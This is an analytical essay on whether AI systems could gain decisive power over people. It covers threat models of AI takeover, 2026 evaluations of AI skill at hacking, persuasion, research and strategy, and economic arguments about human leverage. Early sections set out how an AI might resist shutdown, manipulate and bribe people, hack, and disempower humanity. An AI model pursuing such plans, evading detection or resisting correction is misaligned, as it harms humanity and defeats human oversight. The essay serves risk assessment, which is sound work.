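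The closest any country has come to such an advantage may be the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States might have been able to turn it into lasting control by threatening or attacking any country that tried to build a bomb. This is uncertain, since the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived losing vast territory and millions of soldiers. American leaders didn't try it, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Bostrom argues that an AI might be less reluctant, because it could lack a human's moral qualms and aversion to risk, and a single unified system would not have to worry about conspirators turning on each other.

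An AI seeking control today would also have to deal with other countries' nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes weapons that would give a country a sweeping advantage but leave its rival able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists capabilities that some writers expect to overcome nuclear deterrence, including huge swarms of autonomous drones and cyberattacks that completely disable an enemy's ability to strike back. Nobody knows whether such attacks are possible. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are hard to find, and an attacker that missed even one could lose several cities.

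It is also unclear whether a single ability could give an AI this much power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions whether cyberattacks would be enough, and whether persuasion and propaganda could achieve the same result without violence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that first plans and gathers resources and skills, then gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. The AI would need several abilities to carry out this plan, but not all of them at the start.

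An AI that was at first only able to resist correction might become more powerful. If nobody can switch it off, it has time to earn more money, improve its technology and recruit more helpers. North Korea has survived without becoming dominant because its economy is small and its neighbours' economies have grown much faster. An AI whose resources grew faster than everyone else's might eventually gain control, even if it had no decisive advantage when people first failed to stop it.

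### Is AI research the one task that yields the rest?

Most of Bostrom's superpowers bring in resources such as money, helpers or weapons. Intelligence amplification is different because it could give an AI the abilities it lacks. An AI that was bad at persuasion but excellent at AI research could design a successor that was good at both. Bostrom expects that a system with this superpower could use it to acquire all the others. In his takeover scenario, scientists first build an AI that still depends on its programmers. Once it becomes better than they are at designing AI, it improves itself rapidly in what he calls an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expects a country racing to superintelligence to follow a similar plan, automating AI development and then using the result to develop technologies that give it a decisive advantage.

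If this is right, an AI would need to be superior at only one task to begin with, and any list of its other weaknesses would soon be out of date. Outsiders would also have fewer chances to stop an AI that gains power through AI research than one that gains it through trading, because the trader needs other people to trade with it, work for it and sell it chips. An AI that improves itself could do much of the work on computers its developer already owns. The developer could stop it by limiting its computing time or refusing to use its designs, but developers want better AI and might welcome the progress.

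However, skill at AI research may not be enough to acquire every other skill. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion points out that an AI couldn't get secret military and government information until people trusted it, and that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. A rival project might catch up during the delay. Learning to persuade people may also take time, since a system might have to talk to many of them to find out what works. If these delays are long, the AI would remain worse than people at some important tasks for a while.

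Being excellent at AI research also doesn't give a system a reason to seek power. If it only built what its developer asked for, the developer would gain the power, much as the American government did from the Manhattan Project. Partly for this reason, *Not all capabilities will be created equal* singles out strategic ability as the capability to watch. It claims that existential risk from AI won't come before agents that match humans at strategy, but will probably come soon after them.

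An AI may need only human-level strategy, which is far less than the strategic superpower Bostrom describes. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion argues that a system that plans no better than an ordinary person could use a great talent for hacking, persuasion or making money to get help with AI research. Superhuman strategy alone seems less promising, because a brilliant planner with no money, allies or computing power has few ways to carry out its plans. Bostrom thinks such a system might still get human programmers to concentrate on improving it, but it would then depend on their cooperation. The smallest combination that looks sufficient on paper is therefore superhuman skill at AI research, roughly human skill at strategy, and a goal that conflicts with what people want. A system with that combination could start out worse than people at everything else.

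## How do the AI systems of 2026 compare with people on those tasks?

The AI systems of 2026 are better than people at some of the key tasks and much worse at others. They change strangers' minds in text chats more effectively than champion debaters do, and they can take over a simulated company network without human help. They have solved a few mathematical problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. But when researchers gave AI agents open questions from AI research, the agents wrote papers that experts rejected. There is no good evidence yet that any system combines superhuman skill at AI research with roughly human skill at strategy, the combination that in theory looks sufficient for humans to lose power to AI.

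### Jagged ability

Researchers call this mixture of strong and weak performance "jagged" ability. People are uneven too, but someone who can do the hard problems in a textbook can nearly always do the easy ones. AI systems often break this pattern. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, sorted 226 hacking challenges by how difficult it expected them to be. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's flagship model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges but only 30 per cent of the "Medium" ones.

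Because AI systems' abilities are jagged, it is risky to infer one from another. We can safely assume that a person who can break into a well-protected database can also plan a week's work, but for an AI system we would need separate evidence that it can plan.

### Time horizons

The best-known attempt to sum up an AI system's ability in one number is the time horizon, a measure associated with the research non-profit METR. It is the length of the longest tasks that a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. A system with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take experts two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

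To estimate a horizon, researchers fit a curve to a system's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simple version of the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the system is at least 80 per cent reliable only on tasks that take an expert half an hour or less. Its horizon is therefore two hours or thirty minutes, depending on how much failure its user can tolerate.

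The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses the 80 per cent standard for hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. In February the institute had estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated from METR's results that the horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months, which would mean roughly a sevenfold increase each year.

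These tests are now too easy for the strongest models, so those models' estimated time horizons are closer to minimums than to precise measurements. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80 per cent, researchers need tasks that it often fails. The institute's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though the institute limited how much text it could process. METR has the same problem and regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

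Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a general problem in which tests expected to stay difficult for years become too easy for AI within months. But AI still has trouble with long tasks in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that would take a person longer.

### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

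A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

These networks are easier to attack than those of most large organisations because the model starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but says it cannot tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. The comparison with people relies on an estimate of how long they would take, since the institute did not report a contest between models and human hackers.

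OpenAI made a stronger claim in September, when *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the first time the company has given a model that rating. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and used them to take control.

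Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI and reached a more limited conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which involve real software and devices, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra solved none in the most difficult group, and Irregular says its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating, but the two sets of experts may have chosen different targets, since "hardened" can describe anything from a standard browser to a system with every available protection.

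Astra's hacking ability is also uneven. In a set of smaller exercises, it succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent of the time at evasion (avoiding detection). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent at evasion, so Astra is much better than Sol at breaking in but barely better at staying hidden. An AI would need both skills to keep copies of itself running on other people's computers.

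Neither OpenAI nor Irregular gives scores for human experts on the same challenges. Astra found flaws in widely used software that people had missed, so it is better than most human hackers at some things. But these results don't show that it is better than the best human teams, and they fall far short of Bostrom's standard of outperforming the rest of civilisation combined.

### Persuasion

Of the key tasks, persuasion has the best comparison between AI and people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI models with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, typically for 14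 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. They measured persuasion against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further. Canvassers from a professional fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI models moved it 5.9 points further.

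The AI mostly won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. Across people and AI models, the total number of claims predicted how much opinion moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims.

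This advantage matters even though it comes from volume rather than better arguments, because nobody can make a misaligned AI write slowly. Training didn't help people much. After 43 of the debaters had spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI that beat them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

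When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months after the conversation.

The experiments also leave out much of what makes persuasion hard outside a survey. The participants didn't know their persuaders, had volunteered to talk, and had at most £1 at stake. A minister deciding whether to hand an AI control of a power grid would have advisers, rivals and far more to lose, and might trust an old friend over an articulate stranger. The results therefore support the idea that AI could sway many people slightly while it keeps talking to them, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could manipulate the few people whose decisions matter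 most.

### Research in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test research ability because a computer can check a proof. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose the 68 hardest-looking and most interesting unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

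With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The models also had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that allows automatic checking. This can add so much work that a model might find a proof and still fail the test. When another OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

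The number of solutions rose quickly after that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of those solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released together that month. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

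It is harder to say how AI compares with mathematicians overall. On the problems it solved first, AI did better than everyone who had tried them. But Epoch AI did not pay a group of mathematicians to work on the same 68 problems for the same few months, so nobody knows how many of the problems they would have solved. Companies may also report their successes without their failures. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra in August, it acknowledged that other attempts had failed but did not say how many, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out. Epoch AI's test avoids this problem because it counts every failure.

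Most other sciences also need experiments, which depend on more than knowledge. The best models now score far higher on the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions than experts with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38 per cent. But the institute warns that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as helpful in a laboratory as an experienced researcher.

### Research on AI itself

AI research matters most here because skill at it could give a system the abilities it lacks. Anthropic says Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company now finds its progress depends on how fast people can review the code. A company can therefore automate most of its programming without doubling its speed. If writing code was half the work of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes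 55 per cent as long as before, because the other half hasn't changed.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can do the rest of the work. They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published them. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The researchers gave each team's question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days and $3,000 of model usage to write its own paper. Members of the original teams then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

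The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with ideas much like those of the original teams, tried them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on them too soon. They could consult AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, although the experiments needed rethinking.

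The comparison is not entirely fair to the agents. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The original teams had also spent months on their questions. However, both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a bigger budget probably would not have prevented their failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar problems.

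Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the result fits the difference between mathematics and AI research. A model can check whether its proof is correct, while a researcher with an open question has to decide which experiments to run and when the evidence is good enough. If AI systems remain poor at those decisions, they can speed up human researchers but can't yet replace them, and an intelligence explosion would still depend on people.

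### Strategy

Strategy is hard to score outside games because real strategic decisions rarely have a known right answer. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. But Meta built Cicero specifically for Diplomacy, with a separate planning program, and it could not use alliances for anything outside the game.

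War games are closer to real decisions but harder to interpret. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed in important details. Because the study measured only how far the two agreed, it can't show which chose better.

The tests of hacking and research give more recent evidence about planning. Irregular tests models on ten long attack scenarios that require them to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. Astra completed nine of them at least once, with an average success rate of 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues planned much less well. One set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both abandoned their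 most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

The hacking scenarios have a clear goal, and a failed step is usually obvious. In research, a poor plan can look fine for days. Gaining power over people would probably be more like research, because an AI would have to judge whether an ally was loyal or a plan was worth continuing without anyone telling it whether it was right. The agents tested in mid-2026 were worse than a competent human researcher at this kind of strategic judgment.

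### Earning and managing money

The donation experiment shows that AI can be better than professionals at getting money from people. Running a business takes other skills, and older models were bad at it. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic staff, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

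Customers also talked it into giving discounts and free goods. A system that is good at persuading people can therefore still be easy to persuade, which is a serious weakness if it has to manage money. Newer models ran the shop better later that year, but when The Wall Street Journal installed a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters convinced it to give away its stock.

In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for about two weeks, and four lost money. Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, but the models did not come close to the steady profits of the best human funds. All these experiments used models at least a generation older than Astra, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest systems could earn now.

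### Physical work

People probably have their largest lead in physical work. In the 1980s the roboticist Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Language models have sharpened this contrast because developers can train them on a vast supply of text, while no comparable record exists of how people find things in a drawer by touch.

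Companies have started to use general-purpose robots, mostly for narrow jobs. In 2025, humanoid robots made by Figure loaded metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, repeating one task in a space arranged for it. Another company, Physical Intelligence, showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to them, though they worked slowly and made mistakes. When 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot that October, it planned to have people remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Robots may have improved since, but at that point a new employee could still learn most manual jobs faster than robots could and do them more reliably.

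### Why a test score is not power

A test gives a system a goal, the tools to reach it and permission to try, all of which it may lack outside the test. CRUX's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an experiment in which an agent had to publish a simple iPhone app. Many tests measure whether a model can write such an app, but getting it into Apple's store involves many other steps, such as signing it. A system trying to gain power would face many more such obstacles, including checks by banks, contracts and people who want to know who they are dealing with.

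Opponents also change their behaviour. A company that discovers a break-in can disconnect its computers, and a voter who feels manipulated can stop replying. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that success in artificial settings doesn't necessarily carry over to real cyber defence, and the same is probably true of attack. Defenders can use the models too. In a two-week exercise, staff at the UK AI Security Institute used AI to look for faults in a test version of their own research platform, and fixed several real ones.

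How well a system performs also depends on what its developer allows it to do. Claude Fable 5 scored 93 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the testing company Vals AI had an older model answer the questions that Fable 5 refused. The score fell to 56 per cent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Such restrictions limit what people can do with a model, but a misaligned model might find a way around them.

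Scores can also understate danger. The UK AI Security Institute expects models to do better on its simulated networks if they can process more text than it allowed. And if nobody notices a system's failures, it needs to succeed only once. A system that breaks into 3 networks out of 10 would be an unreliable employee, but it could still do great harm if it can easily try ten thousand networks. The same success rate is much less useful for a plan that depends on one irreversible step, such as openly defying a government.

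| Task | Recent result | Comparison with people | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts; Astra solved 86 of 226 real-system challenges | The network would take a person an estimated 20 hours | No defenders on the network; no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests |
| Persuasion | AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 more than canvassers | Better than the experts tested | Text chats between strangers; most of the effect faded |
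| Mathematics | Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems within budget, and 5 with extra attempts | Nobody had solved these problems before | No group of mathematicians tried the same set under the same limits |
| AI research | Agents did the engineering, but graders rejected both papers | Worse than the original teams | Two papers; graders knew that AI wrote them |
| Strategy | Astra averaged 59 per cent on long attack scenarios; research agents planned badly | Probably worse on open-ended problems | Few tests have a clear right answer |
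| Running a business | Claude lost money running a shop in 2025 | Worse than a competent shopkeeper | Old model; one small shop |
| Physical work | Robots did narrow factory and household jobs in 2025 | Slower and less reliable at most manual work | Mostly companies' own demonstrations |

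## Would the tasks that AI does badly leave humans with leverage?

People are still far ahead of AI at physical work, and AI runs on chips, electricity and buildings that people make and repair. This might give people leverage, the power that comes from being able to withhold something another party needs. Whether it does depends first on how tasks combine. Being bad at one task matters little if each side's best ability decides the contest, but it can mean losing if every ability is needed at once.

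Suppose we score people and an AI on four tasks. The numbers here are invented, and people score 1 on everything.

| Task | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | 10 |
| Hacking | 1 | 10 |
| Persuasion | 1 | 2 |
| Physical production | 1 | 0.1 |

If the best score decides, the AI leads by 10 to 1. If the weakest score decides, people lead by 1 to 0.1. A rule in between is the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root:

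(10 × 10 × 2 × 0.1)^(1/4) ≈ 2.1

The AI leads by about 2.1 to 1 under this rule. The scores are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell who would win from a list of what AI does well and badly.

Real conflicts mix these rules. Destroying something usually depends more on an attacker's best ability, while keeping it running depends more on the operator's worst. An attacker that wants to shut down a power grid needs only one way in, so its best ability may be enough. An AI that had to run the grid by itself would be limited by its worst ability, because it would need to do everything from forecasting demand to replacing burnt-out transformers.

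An AI could also get people to do the tasks it is bad at. If people did all its physical production as well as they do their own, its score on that task would rise from 0.1 to 1. It would then lead people by about 3.8 to 1 on the geometric mean and tie with them on the weakest score. So even if the weakest score determines who has power, people have leverage only if they can refuse to help.

### Weak links in the economy

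Economists have studied the weakest-score rule in detail because it affects how much AI could speed up economic growth. Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the limiting tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers can do certain calculations very fast, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing.

A standard formula describes how output depends on such tasks. It uses a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When this number is 0.5 and there are two tasks, X and Z, output Y is given by:

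1/Y = 1/X + 1/Z

If an economy does 10 units of analysis and 10 units of repairs, its output is 5. If AI raises analysis to 1,000 units, output rises to 9.9, and even unlimited analysis could only raise it to 10. By the same formula, an unlimited supply of software would raise American output by only about 2 per cent, because software is about 2 per cent of the economy.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used a model of this kind to explain American growth since 1950. They found that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. Most growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If businesses had stopped doing this in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have missed out on 87 per cent of the productivity growth that followed.

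Jones and Tonetti then used the model to project growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The figures are preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

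Other economists think the explosion could come despite weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive while bottlenecks remain, if automation advances fast enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

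However, an AI could take over an economy without making it grow any faster. Slow growth is evidence that people are still doing something essential, but only weak evidence of who is in charge. Jones also warns that weak links might make the dangers of AI arrive sooner even as they delay its benefits. A chain fails when any one link breaks, so someone could do a lot of damage by using an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

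### Which work would stay essential?

Weak links protect people only while machines can't do them. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, asks what would happen if AI could do every kind of work, given enough computing power. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, decision making, policing and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. It might include hospitality, live performance, crafts and the work of judges.

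Restrepo shows that AI would eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people might continue to do some of it too. If AI did only some bottleneck tasks and left the rest to people, AI output would keep growing with the supply of computing power while human output stayed the same, creating an ever larger surplus of what AI produced and a shortage of what people produced. At some point, it would become worthwhile to move computing power into people's tasks, even if AI did them inefficiently.

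AI can therefore end people's leverage over a task just by being able to do it at an affordable cost, even if it is no better at the task than they are. In Restrepo's model, a job that takes a person an hour might take an enormous amount of computing, but if computing power keeps growing, using that much on the job eventually becomes worthwhile. Even if a robot took a week to fix a pump that a plumber could fix in an hour, the plumber would be dispensable if there were enough robots and the pump could wait.

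People's share of income would also shrink. Restrepo values each worker's labour by the computing power needed to replace it. The human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁸ operations a second, at the top of the range he gives, so eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁷. If the world's computers reached 10³⁰ operations a second, human labour would earn at most about 0.8 per cent of all income, and the rest would go to whoever owned the computers.

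Restrepo still expects wages as a whole to be higher than before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He argues that a group of workers could always set up an AI-free zone and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to stay. But he acknowledges that this reasoning fails if the zone also needs land or other limited resources, because the workers would have to compete with the AI economy for those resources.

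His examples are more worrying for human power than for human income. Much of governing is decision making, policing and defence, and he expects AI to be able to do all three. The jobs he thinks most likely to remain human, such as music and hotel work, are ones where nobody would treat a stoppage as an emergency. A world where people earned a good living from these jobs could be pleasant, but going on strike would give them little influence over an army.

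### Trade with someone who is better at everything

People could still find work even if AI were better than them at every task. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least of what it could have done instead.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 analyses or 20 repairs, while a person can do 1 analysis or 2 repairs. The AI gives up 5 analyses for each repair it does, but the person gives up only half an analysis, so the person should do repairs. Every two repairs the person does save the AI six minutes, which is enough time for 10 more analyses, and the two can share that gain.

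The person's income depends on the price of the AI's time, because no customer will pay a person more for a repair than the same repair by the AI would cost. If an hour of AI time costs $1,000, a repair by the AI costs $50, so the person, who does two repairs an hour, can earn up to $100 an hour. But if AI time is plentiful at $1 an hour, a repair costs 5 cents and the person earns at most 10 cents an hour. Repairs are still the person's best option, since analyses would bring in only 1 cent an hour. Both sides still gain from trade, but the person earns far less.

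Comparative advantage offers humans limited reassurance because, as *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, the principle implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. The price of an hour of AI work matters much more.

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks this price could stay high. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argues that people could still earn good wages even if AI becomes better than them at every task, because computing power will always be limited, and AI needs it while people don't. He imagines an AI that produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, compared with $200 for a human doctor. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, using it on medicine would be wasteful, so the human doctor would keep her job even though the AI is five times better at it.

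The example depends on computing power staying expensive. Once there is enough computing power to do all the engineering worth $2,000, any extra goes to less valuable uses, and the price falls. If it falls to $900, a patient who sees the AI doctor gets $1,000 of value and is $100 better off, so the human doctor can charge no more than $100 for an appointment worth $200 to the patient. If the price falls below $800, patients are better off with the AI even if the human doctor works for free.

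Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so AI's time stays scarce relative to what people could use it for. That could happen, but only if demand for AI keeps up with supply, and he doesn't show that it must.

According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the AI in the repair example became cheaper at that rate, the person's maximum wage would drop from 10 cents an hour to less than 1 cent within a year. But the most capable systems are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, while the world has more than three billion human workers. The same memory could run billions of agents built on efficient open models. Scarcity may therefore protect people from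 competition with the best AI for some years, but it may give them little protection from AI that is slightly worse.

### Wages that nobody could live on

Even expensive computing power would not help people if, as Moravec feared, machines bid up the price of the things they need to live. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that this is likely in the long run. He begins with a common model of the economy:

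Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Here Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or any other resource that investment can't increase. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output that one more worker produces. AI that can do any job counts as labour, so building more of it raises L.

To see the effect, let a be 0.6, b be 0.3 and c be 0.1. If AI increases the labour supply a thousandfold and investors expand capital by the same factor, the wage changes by a factor of:

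1000^(0.6 − 1) × 1000^0.3 = 1000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.5

Wages halve because a thousand times more workers share the same land. Better technology could make up for this by doubling A. Barnett thinks it might do so for many years, since AI would also speed up invention, but he doubts technology can improve forever. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

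Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation set a lower limit on wages. When pay fell too low, the population shrank, workers became scarce, and pay recovered. AI workers that needed less energy than a human body could push wages below that limit, because the supply of labour would keep growing while people went hungry. Barnett's personal guess is that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125, after allowing for laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer to deal with people.

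Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. When Smith reposted his essay on his blog, Noahpinion, two years later, he wrote that the real economic danger was AI using up too much land and energy. He now favours some legal limit on data centres. But he also thinks factories for advanced chips are so costly that a shortage of chips, rather than energy, may limit the amount of AI. People don't need those chips to survive, so that shortage would protect their wages. The main question is whether people also need the resource that limits AI.

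### What happened to working horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines made unnecessary, but the number of working horses in Britain kept growing even as railways took over long-distance transport in the nineteenth century. Horses still had to carry passengers and goods to and from the station. They were a weak link in the transport system, so better trains made them more valuable.

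Motor vehicles then took over the short trips as well. Britain had more than three million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which these horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Smith puts more weight on other factors, such as the expensive city land needed for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals. Either way, the number of horses fell even though they still had a comparative advantage in pulling things.

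The number of American horses has since recovered to between 6 and 7 million, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing them. In Restrepo's terms, horses moved from bottleneck work to supplementary work. Many live more comfortably than a cab horse did in 1900, but their numbers now depend on people liking to own them.

Unlike the horses that cars replaced, people own the companies that build AI and could live on profits or taxes if wages collapsed. They can also vote, organise and understand what is happening. But they could rely on this income only while they controlled the government, as with Moravec's taxes on robot industries.

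### From income to leverage

Income and power often go together, but people can have one without the other. A retired couple with a large pension has no leverage over the company that pays it, because they no longer do anything the company needs. A badly paid worker who is the only person able to restart a power station has a lot of leverage while the power is out. AI could therefore make people rich but powerless, or leave them poor but still able to bargain.

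Doing important work gives people leverage only if others can't manage without it for long and enough of the workers stop together, as British coal miners found. Early in 1974 an industrial dispute in the mines left power stations so short of coal that the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost it, and his successor gave the miners a large pay rise. When the miners struck again in 1984, the government had built up huge stocks of coal and arranged for power stations to burn more oil, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strikers held out for a year and went back without an agreement.

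For people to have similar leverage over an AI, three things would have to be true:

- People must be able to withhold essential work together.
- The AI must be unable to replace that work before the refusal hurts it.
- The AI must be unable to pay, persuade or threaten enough of them into doing the work anyway.

Joint refusal is harder than it sounds because an AI would not need everyone's help. Suppose it needed a million people, about one person in 8,000, to run its power stations, chip factories and data centres. The other 7,999 could refuse without affecting it, unless they could stop the one who agreed. Those million workers would also be in a strong position to ask for high pay, so they would give up more money by refusing.

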